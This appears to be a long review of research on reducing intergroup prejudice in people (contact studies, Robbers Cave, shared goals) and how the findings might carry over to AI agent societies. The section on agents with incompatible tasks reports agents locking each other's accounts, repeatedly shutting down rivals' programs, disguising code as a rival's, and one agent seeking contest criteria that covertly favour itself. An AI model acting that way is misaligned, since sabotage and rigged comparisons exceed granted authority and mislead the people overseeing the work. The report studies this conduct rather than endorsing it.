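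Surveys can also miss a real improvement. In field experiments that brought Christians and Muslims together in Iraq and Nigeria, some discriminatory behavior fell while attitudes stayed the same. *Stuck on Intergroup Attitudes* (Brauer, 2023) argues that changing attitudes is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing behavior, and that researchers should target behavior directly. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood et al., 2025) found that confronting people about prejudice reduced stereotyping and strengthened their intention to avoid expressing prejudice, but did not change their reported beliefs.

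The best method can depend on what is measured. *One Size Might Not Fit All* (2026) compared several interventions on Jewish Israelis' attitudes toward Palestinian citizens of Israel. Messages about social norms raised support for social change the most, while correcting mistaken ideas about what the other group thinks was effective at reducing prejudice. *Examining the effectiveness of interventions to reduce discriminatory behavior at work* (2024) pooled 70 articles and found that too few studies measured behavior to show which interventions are suited to reducing workplace discrimination.

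Follow-up is rarer still. Of the 319 light touch experiments, 8% (about 26) measured anything a day or more later, and 1% (about three) did so a month later. Paluck and colleagues left out hostility between political parties, but other researchers have studied how long reductions in it last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce this hostility in the United States. The treatments shifted feelings by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks.

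Some effects last longer. In one series of field experiments, volunteers visited voters at home, talked with them about transgender people or undocumented immigrants, and encouraged them to see things from those people's perspective. Prejudice fell, and the researchers could still detect the change months later.

Nearly two-thirds of the experiments took place among college students, who are easy to recruit, and only about 2% among people at work. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?* (Hsieh, Faulkner and Wickes, 2021), a meta-analysis of field experiments, found larger effects in schools and colleges than among adults, so the experiments probably overstate how well the interventions would work elsewhere.

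### What the field's defenders reply

Many psychologists are more optimistic. Miles Hewstone, a psychologist quoted in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, wrote that researchers could now give an "emphatic 'yes'" to the question of whether contact, the most famous method, works.

Hsieh and colleagues report the most encouraging results for prejudice reduction in general. Their 69 interventions, all tested in real settings with 24,378 participants in total, improved attitudes by an average of 0.51, and the effects lasted. If that is right, the laboratory average is too low.

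However, the interventions differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that the effect of a new intervention would probably fall between −0.90 and 1.92 (the prediction interval). If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new intervention in four would make attitudes worse. Hsieh adds in Monash Lens' *What really works to reduce prejudice in the real world?* that few of the interventions involved adults in ordinary community settings.

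Another defense is that the science is sound but organizations apply it badly. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader et al., 2022) describes a "profound gap" between research on bias and its practical use, and attributes it partly to a misunderstanding of what implicit bias is. Poor application may explain why some workplace programs disappoint, but not why effects shrink when researchers repeat their own experiments with more people.

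The best defense of brief laboratory studies is that they are meant to show how an intervention works, not to change society. In a laboratory, researchers can vary the message, the messenger and the length of the treatment one at a time, which is difficult in a workplace or a soccer league. Paluck and colleagues accept this defense and recommend such experiments, provided that researchers also measure outcomes later. *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) quotes *Why Depolarization is Hard*, which calls the treatments "valuable tools for testing the psychological mechanisms of polarization" but not a scalable solution on their own.

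This defense is more persuasive for AI agents than for people. An exercise that wears off in two weeks is of little use to an employer, who can't repeat it before every decision an employee makes. A developer can include the same text in an agent's prompt for every decision at almost no cost. The developer therefore needs a mechanism that works reliably at the moment of choice, and laboratory studies of people can provide evidence of one.

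### Four grades of evidence

We grade each method by whether its studies are randomized, measure behavior and find lasting effects, because these criteria separate good evidence from bad in this field. A method that falls between two rows gets the lower grade.

| Grade | Randomized studies | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Several independent ones that agree | Behavior | Lasting |
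| Moderate | Several that mostly agree, or one large one | Behavior in at least one | Brief or unknown |
| Weak | Few, small or conflicting | Often only statements | Brief or unknown |
| None | No test, or only tests that found no reduction | | |

Each method needs separate grades for people and for agents, because a method that works on one may not work on the other. Overall, the evidence in people is moderate. There are hundreds of randomized studies, and most of the large ones found some effect, but few tracked behavior for long.

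The criteria have to be adapted for agents. Since each society counts as a single observation, a randomized study has to assign whole societies to conditions. Independent evidence should cover several model families, given how differently GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved in Chen's experiment. An effect lasts if it is still there many rounds later or in a new session. A change that stays in place, such as a hidden label, has to keep working as the agents build up a history to count as lasting.

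### When a human method should carry over to agents

The human experiments mostly study animus toward social groups, but an AI agent that favors one arbitrary group over another, such as Blue over Gold, may have no animus toward anyone. Paluck and colleagues defined prejudice as this animus and excluded research on bias without it. Artificial groups were the rarest target in the studies they collected. A method from this literature should still carry over to AI agents if its mechanism exists in the agent, the change persists in memory or weights, and the agent's behavior changes as well as its statements.

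AI agents are more likely to share some mechanisms of prejudice reduction than others. Peer influence relies on people adjusting to what others in their group do, and Chen's scripted histories showed that agents do this too. Appeals to values rely on people's wish to see themselves as consistent and good. A language model may describe itself as consistent and good, but that does not show that a wish to see itself that way guides its choices. To test whether a mechanism operates in agents, an experiment would have to block it and check whether the intervention still reduces bias.

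People automatically retain what they learn, though it may fade. An agent's model starts each call with only its trained weights and the text in its prompt, so any change from a friendly exchange is lost at the next call unless the software saves it to the agent's memory or a developer trains it into the weights. Methods that change the environment avoid this problem because they don't require the agent to remember anything.

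Behavior needs to be tested separately from statements because language models easily produce fair-minded statements. An agent can write that every team deserves equal respect and then give nine points to its own side. Measuring behavior in people often requires a soccer league or a company's personnel records. With agents, it only requires logging whom they helped and what they gave up to help, so researchers have little reason to report only what agents say about other groups.

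Imagined contact, for example, would need all three checks. A Blue agent told to imagine a pleasant conversation with a Gold agent will probably write one. A researcher would have to show that the imagined conversation, rather than the hint that the experimenter wants kindness, changed the agent's choices. The effect would also have to last into a later call, and the Blue agent would have to give Gold agents more points when it could keep those points for itself.

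## Does contact between groups reduce bias?

Contact between groups reduces bias in people, but in the most careful experiments the effect is small and applies mostly to the particular people they met. A search found no similar experiments on groups of AI agents. The closest evidence suggests that putting agents from different groups together can increase their bias.

Contact means interaction between members of different groups. The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954, when the American military and other institutions had begun to desegregate, that contact reduces prejudice. He warned that when it stays casual, "the more contact the more trouble", and argued that it should meet four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support the arrangement. A desegregated army unit comes close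 to meeting all four, since its soldiers hold the same rank, need one another to do their tasks and answer to officers who enforce the rules.

Psychologists have proposed three main ways contact might reduce bias. It may give people knowledge that contradicts a stereotype, make them less anxious about meeting members of the other group, or increase their empathy by helping them see the other group's perspective. The psychologist Thomas Pettigrew has added that contact can lead people to reconsider what their own group regards as normal.

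### From 515 studies to 27

For years, the main evidence that contact reduces prejudice was *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. The average correlation was −0.21, equivalent to an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, and 94% of the samples pointed in the same direction. Allport's conditions helped but did not seem essential, since the correlation was −0.29 in programs designed to meet them and −0.20 elsewhere.

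Only 5% of these studies were experiments, and most of the others were surveys. A survey can't easily show that contact reduces prejudice, because prejudiced people may avoid the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp answered that the correlation was stronger, at −0.28, where people had no choice about the contact. That is a reasonable reply, but random assignment tests more directly whether contact reduces prejudice.

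In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effect at least a day later. Eight of Pettigrew and Tropp's 515 studies qualified. Newer work and studies from other fields brought the total to 27.

The average effect hardly changed, at 0.39, and 24 of 27 comparisons favored contact. But the smaller collection contains no study of racial or ethnic contact among people over 25, although desegregating workplaces and housing was one of the original reasons for the research. Without the studies of prejudice against disabled people, the average effect falls to 0.20. None of the 27 experiments systematically varied Allport's conditions, so they cannot show whether those conditions matter.

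The two reviews also disagree about the results of better studies. Pettigrew and Tropp found the largest effects in experiments, averaging about 0.71. But their 36 experimental samples had only about 82 people each. With 41 people per group, an observed effect must be at least about 0.43 to be statistically significant, so publication bias could easily have inflated that average. Their best evidence against this is that unpublished studies found slightly larger effects than published ones. However, one of their own statistical corrections for missing studies left no significant effect overall.

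Preregistered experiments have since weakened the case for a large effect. Lowe searched three public registries for contact experiments registered by the end of 2023, and counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as the main ones. The table compares the results with those of earlier reviews, including one by the economist Gwen-Jiro Clochard.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect | Average in preregistered studies |
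|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | No such studies |
| Paluck, Green and Green, 2019 | 27 randomized studies | 0.39 | 0.02 (3 studies) |
| Clochard, 2024 | 44 papers | 0.22 | About 0.13 (13 studies) |
| Lowe, 2025 | 41 preregistered experiments | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Lowe's figure of 0.08 standard deviations is less than two points on the 100-point warmth scale. It comes from the 25 experiments that varied only contact, with no additions such as job training. Programs that combined contact with other elements had an average effect of 0.13.

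The choice of outcomes explains part of the decline. For the 13 experiments in both Lowe's and Clochard's reviews, the average effect was 0.12 in Clochard's analysis and 0.04 in Lowe's. Lowe could not find results for 12 of the 53 eligible experiments, so some weak results may still be missing. But more precise experiments did not report smaller effects, which suggests that selective reporting is no longer a serious problem.

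### Computer classes, soccer and cricket

Three field experiments help explain the small average. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, recruited 849 Christian and Muslim men aged 18 to 25 in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly religious riots. They invited 549 to a free 16-week computer course and kept the other 300 as a control group. About a third of the students joined a class of their own religion, and the rest joined a mixed class. Students met for four hours a week and shared a laptop with the same partner throughout. The course never mentioned prejudice or peace, which made it harder for students to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

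Four to six weeks after the course, the men played a dictator game, in which a player decides how to split money with someone else. Men from mixed classes discriminated less against people of the other religion than men from single-religion classes did, although they agreed with stereotypes just as much.

Men from mixed classes did not discriminate much less than men in the control group, who had taken no course. Most of the difference between mixed and single-religion classes arose because men in single-religion classes had begun to discriminate more. They became more generous to both religions, but especially to their own. Without the control group, contact would have appeared to reduce bias, when it had mainly avoided an increase. This harm from contact within a group may be unusual, however, since Lowe pooled five experiments that could detect it and found no general effect.

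Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, worked with Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Forty-two amateur Christian teams each received three extra players for a two-month league. Chance decided whether those players were Muslims or other Christians. Compared with Christians on all-Christian teams, those with Muslim teammates were:

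- 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims six months after the league.
- 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award.
- 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season.

These are large effects on behavior, but Mousa could not detect any change away from the field. Players received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away. Those from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use it, to attend a mixed social event or to donate to a charity that served both religions. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors. Part of the difference may be that driving to Mosul takes more effort than casting a vote. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects.

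In the third experiment, published in 2021, Lowe randomly assigned Indian men to cricket teams whose players came from one caste or several. Lowe also varied the castes of their opponents, to compare contact with teammates and contact with opponents. Players whose teammates all came from other castes later chose about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. Contact with opponents seemed to have the reverse effect, although the estimates were imprecise.

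Lowe also paid some players for their own performance and others for their team's. Contact with teammates helped about equally under both schemes, so some competition within a team did not cancel the benefit of being teammates. Players also traded more with other-caste participants from other teams and befriended more of them, but these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network.

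### Why the effect rarely reaches strangers

A program that improves relations only among its participants can still be worthwhile, but Allport's followers hoped that contact would also improve attitudes toward the rest of the out-group. Pettigrew and Tropp thought it did, because the correlation between contact and prejudice was almost as strong for attitudes toward the whole out-group (−0.21) as for attitudes toward the people involved (−0.23). Those figures mostly come from different studies. Lowe compared the two kinds of outcome within the same experiments, which is a fairer test, and found that effects on the wider group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller. Only about six experiments of each kind allowed the comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

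People may treat a likable member of the other group as an exception. If so, meeting many members should help more than getting to know one well. An experiment by Anujit Chakraborty and others, which Lowe describes, tested this by assigning Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different one each day. Working with the same person produced stronger friendships and economic ties. Working with a different person each day changed beliefs about Muslims in general, but neither arrangement changed behavior toward Muslims in general.

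Psychologists also disagree about whether people should notice group membership during contact. People who ignore it may get on better as individuals, but they may then fail to connect the good experience with the group, and so have no reason to treat its other members differently. The same trade-off would apply to agents. An agent that cannot see who belongs to Gold cannot apply a good experience with one Gold agent to other Gold agents.

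### Newer trials and the defense of contact

More contact does not reliably produce a larger effect. Lowe describes a vocational program in Afghanistan in which locals and migrants spent more than 300 hours together, but which did not change how locals regarded or treated immigrants. Assigning Hungarian schoolchildren to sit next to classmates of another ethnicity also had no detectable effect in a sample of more than two thousand. After a 12-week program for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers, those in mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. Lowe estimates that about one in four new contact programs would have a negative effect.

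The more encouraging results often involve something besides contact. Two-week camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in India increased friendships between the groups, and the gain lasted at least a year. But having more teammates from the other religion made no difference on average, and lectures about an inclusive national identity may have helped more. In *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) tested a program in Nigeria in which mixed committees of farmers and herders spent money on community projects for 18 months. Lowe reports that attitudes and security improved in the ten communities that took part, compared with five that did not. Most residents never served on a committee, so the researchers think the visible cooperation changed what the community considered normal. The program also included public forums and mediation, so the effect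 of contact is hard to isolate.

Defenders of contact can fairly argue that many trials are too narrow. If cooperation between groups changes the norms of a whole village, an experiment that compares individuals within that village will miss some of the benefit. Half of the programs Lowe reviewed introduced each participant to only one member of the other group, and the median program provided one hour of contact.

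Allport's conditions also matter when researchers vary them directly, as they did with shared goals in the cricket experiment. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties who worked together on a ten-minute task became more tolerant at first whether or not they had equal status, but the effect lasted only among those who did. In an Indian factory, mixed teams improved Hindus' attitudes only on tasks that required close coordination. Yet the 14 in-person experiments that met all four conditions did not have a larger average effect than the rest, so the conditions seem to help but not to be enough.

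Perhaps the best defense of contact is that some forms of it, such as seating schoolchildren differently, cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify them. Lowe recommends that governments keep using contact where it is cheap, and doubts that any other method would do much better under equally strict standards. These are good reasons to keep contact programs, but they do not support the older claim that contact reliably reduces prejudice toward whole groups.

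### What contact means for an AI agent

An agent retains nothing between calls on its own, so contact with another group can affect it only through a line in its prompt, a stored memory or a training example. A line such as "A5 (Gold team) gave you 6 of 10" records one encounter.

An agent can store a conclusion about a whole group in its memory. Wang and colleagues describe agents with a memory that accumulates information across interactions and a reflection step that saves the agent's conclusions for later use. After a dozen fair exchanges, such an agent might save the note "Gold agents are reliable". It would then generalize its good experience to Gold agents it has never met, which people often fail to do. After a few bad exchanges, it could just as easily save a note that Gold agents are unreliable.

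Developers can also train a new version of the model on records of contact between groups. This affects every agent that runs on the new version, including those that have never met anyone from the other group.

The best-known attempt to apply the contact hypothesis to language models, *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), used prompts and training examples. The researchers wrote 108,000 sets of prompts about human groups, using nearly 600 descriptions across 13 dimensions such as religion, age and disability. Each set contained one question in three versions, preceded by a positive story, a negative story or no story. For example, a user could mention admiring deaf students' dedication, or finding them distracting, and then ask whether to collaborate with them on a project. The researchers counted a response as biased if it advised against a friendly act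 or recommended a hostile one.

They tested three open models with 13 billion parameters each. The table gives the share of biased responses to the yes-or-no questions.

| Model | No contact | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 27.5% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Tulu | 10.0% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| NousHermes | 32.4% | 17.5% | 42.8% |

The changes match the contact hypothesis, but the models had no actual contact with anyone. In the positive story, the user admired these students, so advising the user to work with them was simply a sensible answer. The other two kinds of question asked whether an act was likely or frequent, and scores on them were mostly close to 50% with or without a story. Half of these questions concern friendly acts and half concern hostile ones, so a model that always answers "likely" would score exactly 50%, and scores near that level are weak evidence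 about bias.

Raj and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on the prompts, paired with unbiased answers. Training on the yes-or-no questions reduced biased responses to the "likely or unlikely" questions from 50% to about 5% when there was no story. But on questions about frequency that included a positive or negative story, the figure stayed at about 50%. The training did not reduce the model's performance on two other question-answering tests.

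The study shows that fine-tuning can change a model's answers about human groups, but it doesn't show that contact caused the change. The training data supplied the desired answers, so a model could learn to approve of friendly acts and reject hostile ones from those answers alone. The study also measured stereotypes about people, not intergroup bias among agents.

### Could the human mechanisms work in agents?

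Contact between groups is already common in experiments on agents, although nobody designed it as a remedy. Lee's societies paired agents at random, so slightly more than half of all meetings should have been between groups. The agents had equal status and were mostly friendly, yet the gap in trust was still growing after 500 turns. In most of the models that Chen tested, ten rounds of mixed interaction raised favoritism.

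Neither experiment is a fair test of Allport's idea. Lee's agents had no common goal, and Chen's had to divide a fixed number of points between a member of each group, so one could gain only at the other's expense. Neither study varied contact between groups while keeping the amount of interaction constant. But both show that frequent interaction alone does not make agents fair.

Of the three main ways contact reduces bias in humans, knowledge is the most likely to work in agents, because a model can use any information in its prompt. An agent may make assumptions even about an arbitrary group with no reputation to correct. One of Lee's agents assumed that the two groups were rivals, and a record of cooperation between them could contradict that.

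Reduced anxiety is a much less convincing explanation. Chen's agents reported very low moods after members of their own group had mistreated them for five rounds, but what agents report feeling may not match how they choose. After a simulated change of group, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other models usually said they preferred their old group while giving more points to the new one. A researcher would need to show that something like anxiety affects an agent's choices before trying to reduce it.

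This also limits what developers can learn from online contact, which seems relevant because agents communicate by text. In people, online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person contact, and most of those experiments used text messages. But Lowe suggests that people may find online conversations less stressful, or may more easily guess what the researchers want. The first explanation may not apply to agents, and the second would mean part of the effect is not real.

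Empathy is easier for an agent to imitate. It can write a sympathetic account of a Gold agent's situation without meeting that agent, and the text may influence its next decision. Even in people, this kind of exercise can matter more than meeting a member of the other group. Lowe reanalyzed the experiments in which volunteers visited voters at home and found that the conversation reduced prejudice whether or not the volunteer belonged to the group in question. In most comparisons, meeting a member of that group added little or nothing.

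Pettigrew's additional mechanism, a change in what seems normal, fits agents best. Chen's results suggest that agents copy the behavior they observe, so contact should reduce bias if their logs contain mostly fair treatment and increase it if they contain mostly favoritism. What an agent observes in meetings with the other group would then matter more than how many meetings it has. The benefit might also extend to strangers more easily than it does in people, because Chen's agents applied what they had learned to new agents with the same label.

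A developer could therefore give mixed teams work that requires cooperation and keep a record of it. This would change the agents' environment and require no retraining. Simply mixing the teams is riskier, particularly if their members compete for a fixed budget. A developer could also add a history of cooperation that never happened to the agents' logs, but in a working system this false record could mislead them about which agents are reliable.

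The evidence that contact reduces bias in people is moderate. Many randomized experiments found that it does, and some found changes in behavior months later, but effects on strangers are too weak and inconsistent for a higher grade. For AI agents, the evidence grade is "none" because the study by Raj and colleagues did not test how agents treat one another.

A first proper test would randomly assign whole societies to mixed teams that cooperate, mixed teams that compete, single-group teams or no interaction. Afterward, each agent would divide points that it could otherwise keep, first between agents it had worked with and then between strangers. The test needs both single-group and no-interaction societies because, as in Kaduna, working within one group could increase bias and make mixed teams look fair only by comparison.

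## Does working toward a shared goal reduce bias?

Rival groups of people usually become friendlier when they work toward a shared goal and reach it, but their members still tend to prefer their own side. We found no experiment that tested whether a shared goal makes AI agents treat other groups more fairly. Researchers have mostly studied agents whose tasks or beliefs set them against one another, and those agents became hostile.

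Muzafer Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) defines a shared goal as one that both groups find compelling and neither can reach alone. The idea is part of realistic conflict theory, which holds that groups become hostile when one can succeed only at the other's expense, and friendly when each needs the other. If the theory is right, efforts to reduce hostility should start with the groups' goals.

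### The Robbers Cave experiment

In the summer of 1954, Sherif's team brought 22 boys (the count in Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*) to a camp in Oklahoma. The boys were 11 or 12 years old, came from similar families and had never met. They did not know anyone was studying them.

The boys first lived in two separate groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and each group developed its own leaders and rules. The staff then held a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. Soon the boys were calling each other names and raiding each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

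Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, describe what the staff did next. They began with simple contact. Seven times in about a day and a half, they brought the groups together for meals, films or firecrackers and left them alone. The boys sat apart, traded insults and threw mashed potatoes. The staff then created problems that the groups had to solve together:

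- **Water.** The staff secretly shut off the camp's water tank and stuffed sacking into its faucet. Thirsty boys from both groups took turns clearing it for 45 minutes, and some began to play together. At supper they threw food at each other again.
- **A film.** Renting *Treasure Island* would cost more than either group could easily pay. The groups agreed to give $3.50 each, although there were fewer Eagles and each of them therefore paid more. Most boys still sat with their own group to watch.
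- **A truck and tents.** On a trip to a lake, the truck that was to fetch lunch appeared to break down. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to it and pulled it until it started. The staff had also mixed up the tent parts, so the groups had to trade before either could put up a tent.

By the end of the trip, boys from both groups were cooking and eating together. The team had asked about friendships and opinions after the tournament, and now asked again:

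| | Rattlers, before | Rattlers, after | Eagles, before | Eagles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Share of dislikes aimed at the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavorable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

Hostility fell sharply, but the boys still favored their own group. With eleven Rattlers and nine Eagles remaining, a Rattler who ignored group membership would have chosen Eagles for 9 of every 19 friends (47%), and an Eagle would have chosen Rattlers for 11 of every 19 (58%). The Eagles in particular still chose far fewer friends from the other group than this.

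The boys also changed their behavior in a way that cost them money. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone, though they knew it would have bought everything they wanted for themselves.

### Critics of the experiment

Sherif had no comparison camp. Every boy went through the same stages in the same order, so some of the hostility may have faded simply because the tournament was over. The comparison between contact and shared goals was also unfair, because Sherif tested contact for a day and a half immediately after the tournament and shared goals for the four days after that.

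The staff may have affected the results in ways other than setting the problems. The food fights stopped the morning after the water shortage, when the cook told the boys that cleaning up left her too little time to make good meals. Her appeal may have helped as much as working on the faucet together did. The adults who asked the boys about their friends had also been living with them and recording their behavior, and they knew what the experiment was meant to show.

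Sherif ran three such camps, in 1949, 1953 and 1954, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. The 1953 camp failed. The psychologist Gina Perry recounts in *The Lost Boys* that the boys had made friends before the staff split them up, and the staff could not turn the two groups into enemies. Sherif based the published conclusions on the other two camps. *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists the 1953 experiment without mentioning that it failed, and a footnote refers readers to a paper about status within groups. *Them and Us* (2018), a review of Perry's book in the Dublin Review of Books, concludes that Robbers Cave now looks manipulated to fit the theory, but adds that the theory could still be correct.

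In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) acknowledges adding dialogue in places and inferring what some boys felt. The former campers remembered little after sixty years, but what they did recall mostly matched the official record.

The failed 1953 study is evidence against the claim that competition reliably makes groups hostile, because earlier friendships seem to have prevented hostility. It provides little evidence about whether shared goals can reduce hostility, since there was hardly any to begin with.

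### Interdependence as a payoff structure

Later experimenters replaced staged emergencies with prizes, which makes it easier to say exactly what the groups share. In an experiment that Worchel (1973) ran with Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger, reported in *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, a Red group and a Blue group worked for prizes of 50 cents per person under one of three rules. To simplify these rules, the table treats each group's work as either good or poor and assumes that the combined work passes only if both halves are good. Each cell gives Red's prize and then Blue's, in cents.

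| Rule | Both good | Only Red good | Only Blue good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prize for combined work | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Separate prizes | 50, 50 | 50, 0 | 0, 50 |
| One prize for the better group | 50, 0 or 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 0, 50 |

Interdependence is the effect of one group's success on the other's payoff. Suppose that Red's work is good and Blue's improves from poor to good. Red gains 50 cents if they share a joint prize, sees no change if the prizes are separate, and may lose 50 cents if they are in a contest. A shared goal in Sherif's sense requires that the effect be positive and that neither group can win without the other.

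The payoffs give Red a reason to want Blue's work to be good, but they do not determine whom Red's members like or whom they would help when helping does not affect the prize.

### When groups fail together

At Robbers Cave, the staff made sure the groups solved every problem. Worchel's experiment tested what happens when a joint effort fails. In sessions of eight to twelve, 494 students drew colored slips that assigned them to a Red or Blue group. After two tasks under one of the three rules, the groups merged and worked on two more tasks for a joint prize. The experimenter then told them at random that they had succeeded or failed.

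Afterward, the students rated how much they liked each person in the room, from 1 (very much) to 31 (disliked very much). Subtracting the average rating of their own group from that of the other group shows how much they still preferred their own:

| Before merging, the groups had | Gap after joint success | Gap after joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Worked separately | 3.7 | 3.9 |
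| Competed | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Former rivals who failed together liked each other even less than they had right after competing. Worchel suggests that each group had become used to thinking badly of the other and so readily blamed it for the failure. Groups that had cooperated from the start became slightly closer when they failed.

Members still preferred their own group in all six conditions, including the one in which the groups had only ever cooperated. Familiarity may explain part of this preference, since each group had spent half an hour in a separate room before the merger.

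Worchel, Axsom and colleagues (1978), in *Determinants of the Effect of Intergroup Cooperation on Intergroup Attraction*, again found that cooperation did not increase liking between former rivals who failed at their shared task. Cooperation also produced less liking between groups dressed in different uniforms. They reasoned that cooperation works by erasing the old group identities, which uniforms keep visible. A group label on every message might also keep those identities visible among AI agents. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990), in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, tested a similar explanation, that cooperation leads people to see one group instead of two.

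### Cooperative learning in classrooms

Schools have tried to make students depend on one another in ordinary lessons. *Cooperation, Prosocial Behavior, and Academic Performance* describes desegregated American classrooms in which children still separated along ethnic lines whenever they could choose where to sit or play. Its remedy is the "jigsaw" method, in which each child in a small mixed group learns one part of the lesson and teaches it to the others, so the children need one another to learn the whole lesson.

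The jigsaw method became popular, but Vives, Poletti and colleagues (2024), in *Learning With Jigsaw*, describe the evidence for it as scant and mixed. The evidence for cooperation in general is stronger. Johnson, Johnson and Maruyama (1983), in *Interdependence and interpersonal attraction among heterogeneous and homogeneous individuals*, pooled more than 100 studies and found that people like each other more after cooperating. The benefit was larger when their team was not competing against another team, so a teacher who turns mixed groups into rival teams loses some of that benefit.

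Most of this research measures liking or behavior in general. One trial randomly assigned 15 middle schools and followed well over a thousand students, but according to Blueprints, a registry of youth programs, it measured outcomes such as bullying, alcohol use and peer relationships. A drop in bullying would not show that students treated other ethnic groups more fairly. The program's developer also ran the trial.

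Lowe's cricket leagues provide better evidence about behavior, since men from mixed teams later picked more teammates from other castes. The effect was about the same whether Lowe paid players for their own performance or for the team's. The benefit may therefore come from working together, in which case changing only the reward would achieve little.

### Agents that feel threatened

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested part of realistic conflict theory on AI agents. They divided 25 agents into two minimal groups and ran them in a simulated town for three simulated days. Throughout each run, the software added statements about the other group to every agent's perceptions and memory. These said that the other group did or did not threaten the agent's safety and resources (realistic threat), and that it did or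 did not threaten the agent's values and traditions (symbolic threat). The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times.

Realistic threat, the belief that the other group threatens the agents' resources, increased hostile actions the most. If the statistical model codes each threat as absent or present, its coefficients imply about 39% more hostile actions with realistic threat alone, 17% with symbolic threat alone and 40% with both.

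However, the agents' answers to questions about the two groups showed that symbolic threat had raised in-group bias more than realistic threat had. Housing the groups in separate parts of town reduced hostile actions overall, though not those of majority groups, and did not change the agents' attitudes.

The agents had nothing real to fight over. The prompt told them that they felt threatened, so their hostility may only have been role-play. To test this, the researchers extracted the pattern of internal activity that the threat statements produced in the model, then added it to the model's activity while it responded to scenes that mentioned no threat. Its responses became moderately more hostile (d = 0.55 for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat). This is some evidence that the statements do more than assign a role, although the pattern may partly reflect their wording.

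All the agents ran on one model, Mistral Small. The researchers chose it because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Agents also committed fewer hostile actions in the hour after friendly contact with the other group. But the researchers did not assign that contact at random, so agents that were already calmer may have had more of it.

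### Agents with incompatible tasks

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created a real conflict of goals among three copies of the same model. Each copy was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. All three worked on the same server, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

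Every model Anthropic tested began a "turf war". The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the rest or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then reversed its actions. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They explained themselves in messages left with the code, apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide.

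Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest for the fastest version, and the losers gave up their assignments. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust.

The agents were given incompatible goals, which were never withdrawn or replaced with a shared one. The fighting stopped when the agents understood the conflict and agreed to stop pursuing their orders. This fits realistic conflict theory, but Anthropic reports no comparison runs with compatible tasks, so it is unknown how much sabotage the incompatible goals caused. The agents also weren't divided into groups. They were copies of one model that fought each other without any labels, so hiding labels would not have helped.

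### Less conflict is not less bias

Robbers Cave and the work of Abdurahman and colleagues support the claim that removing a conflict of goals stops groups from fighting, and Anthropic's truces are consistent with it. This claim is easy to confuse with a separate one, that adding a shared goal stops groups from favoring their own members.

The claim about favoritism is doubtful. The boys in Tajfel's experiments favored their own group without any conflict, and scarcity did not raise the average bias of the agents in Lee's study. The strongest evidence comes from Del Giudice and colleagues, who found that agents split into factions by label even in purely cooperative games, so a common interest was not enough to remove their bias.

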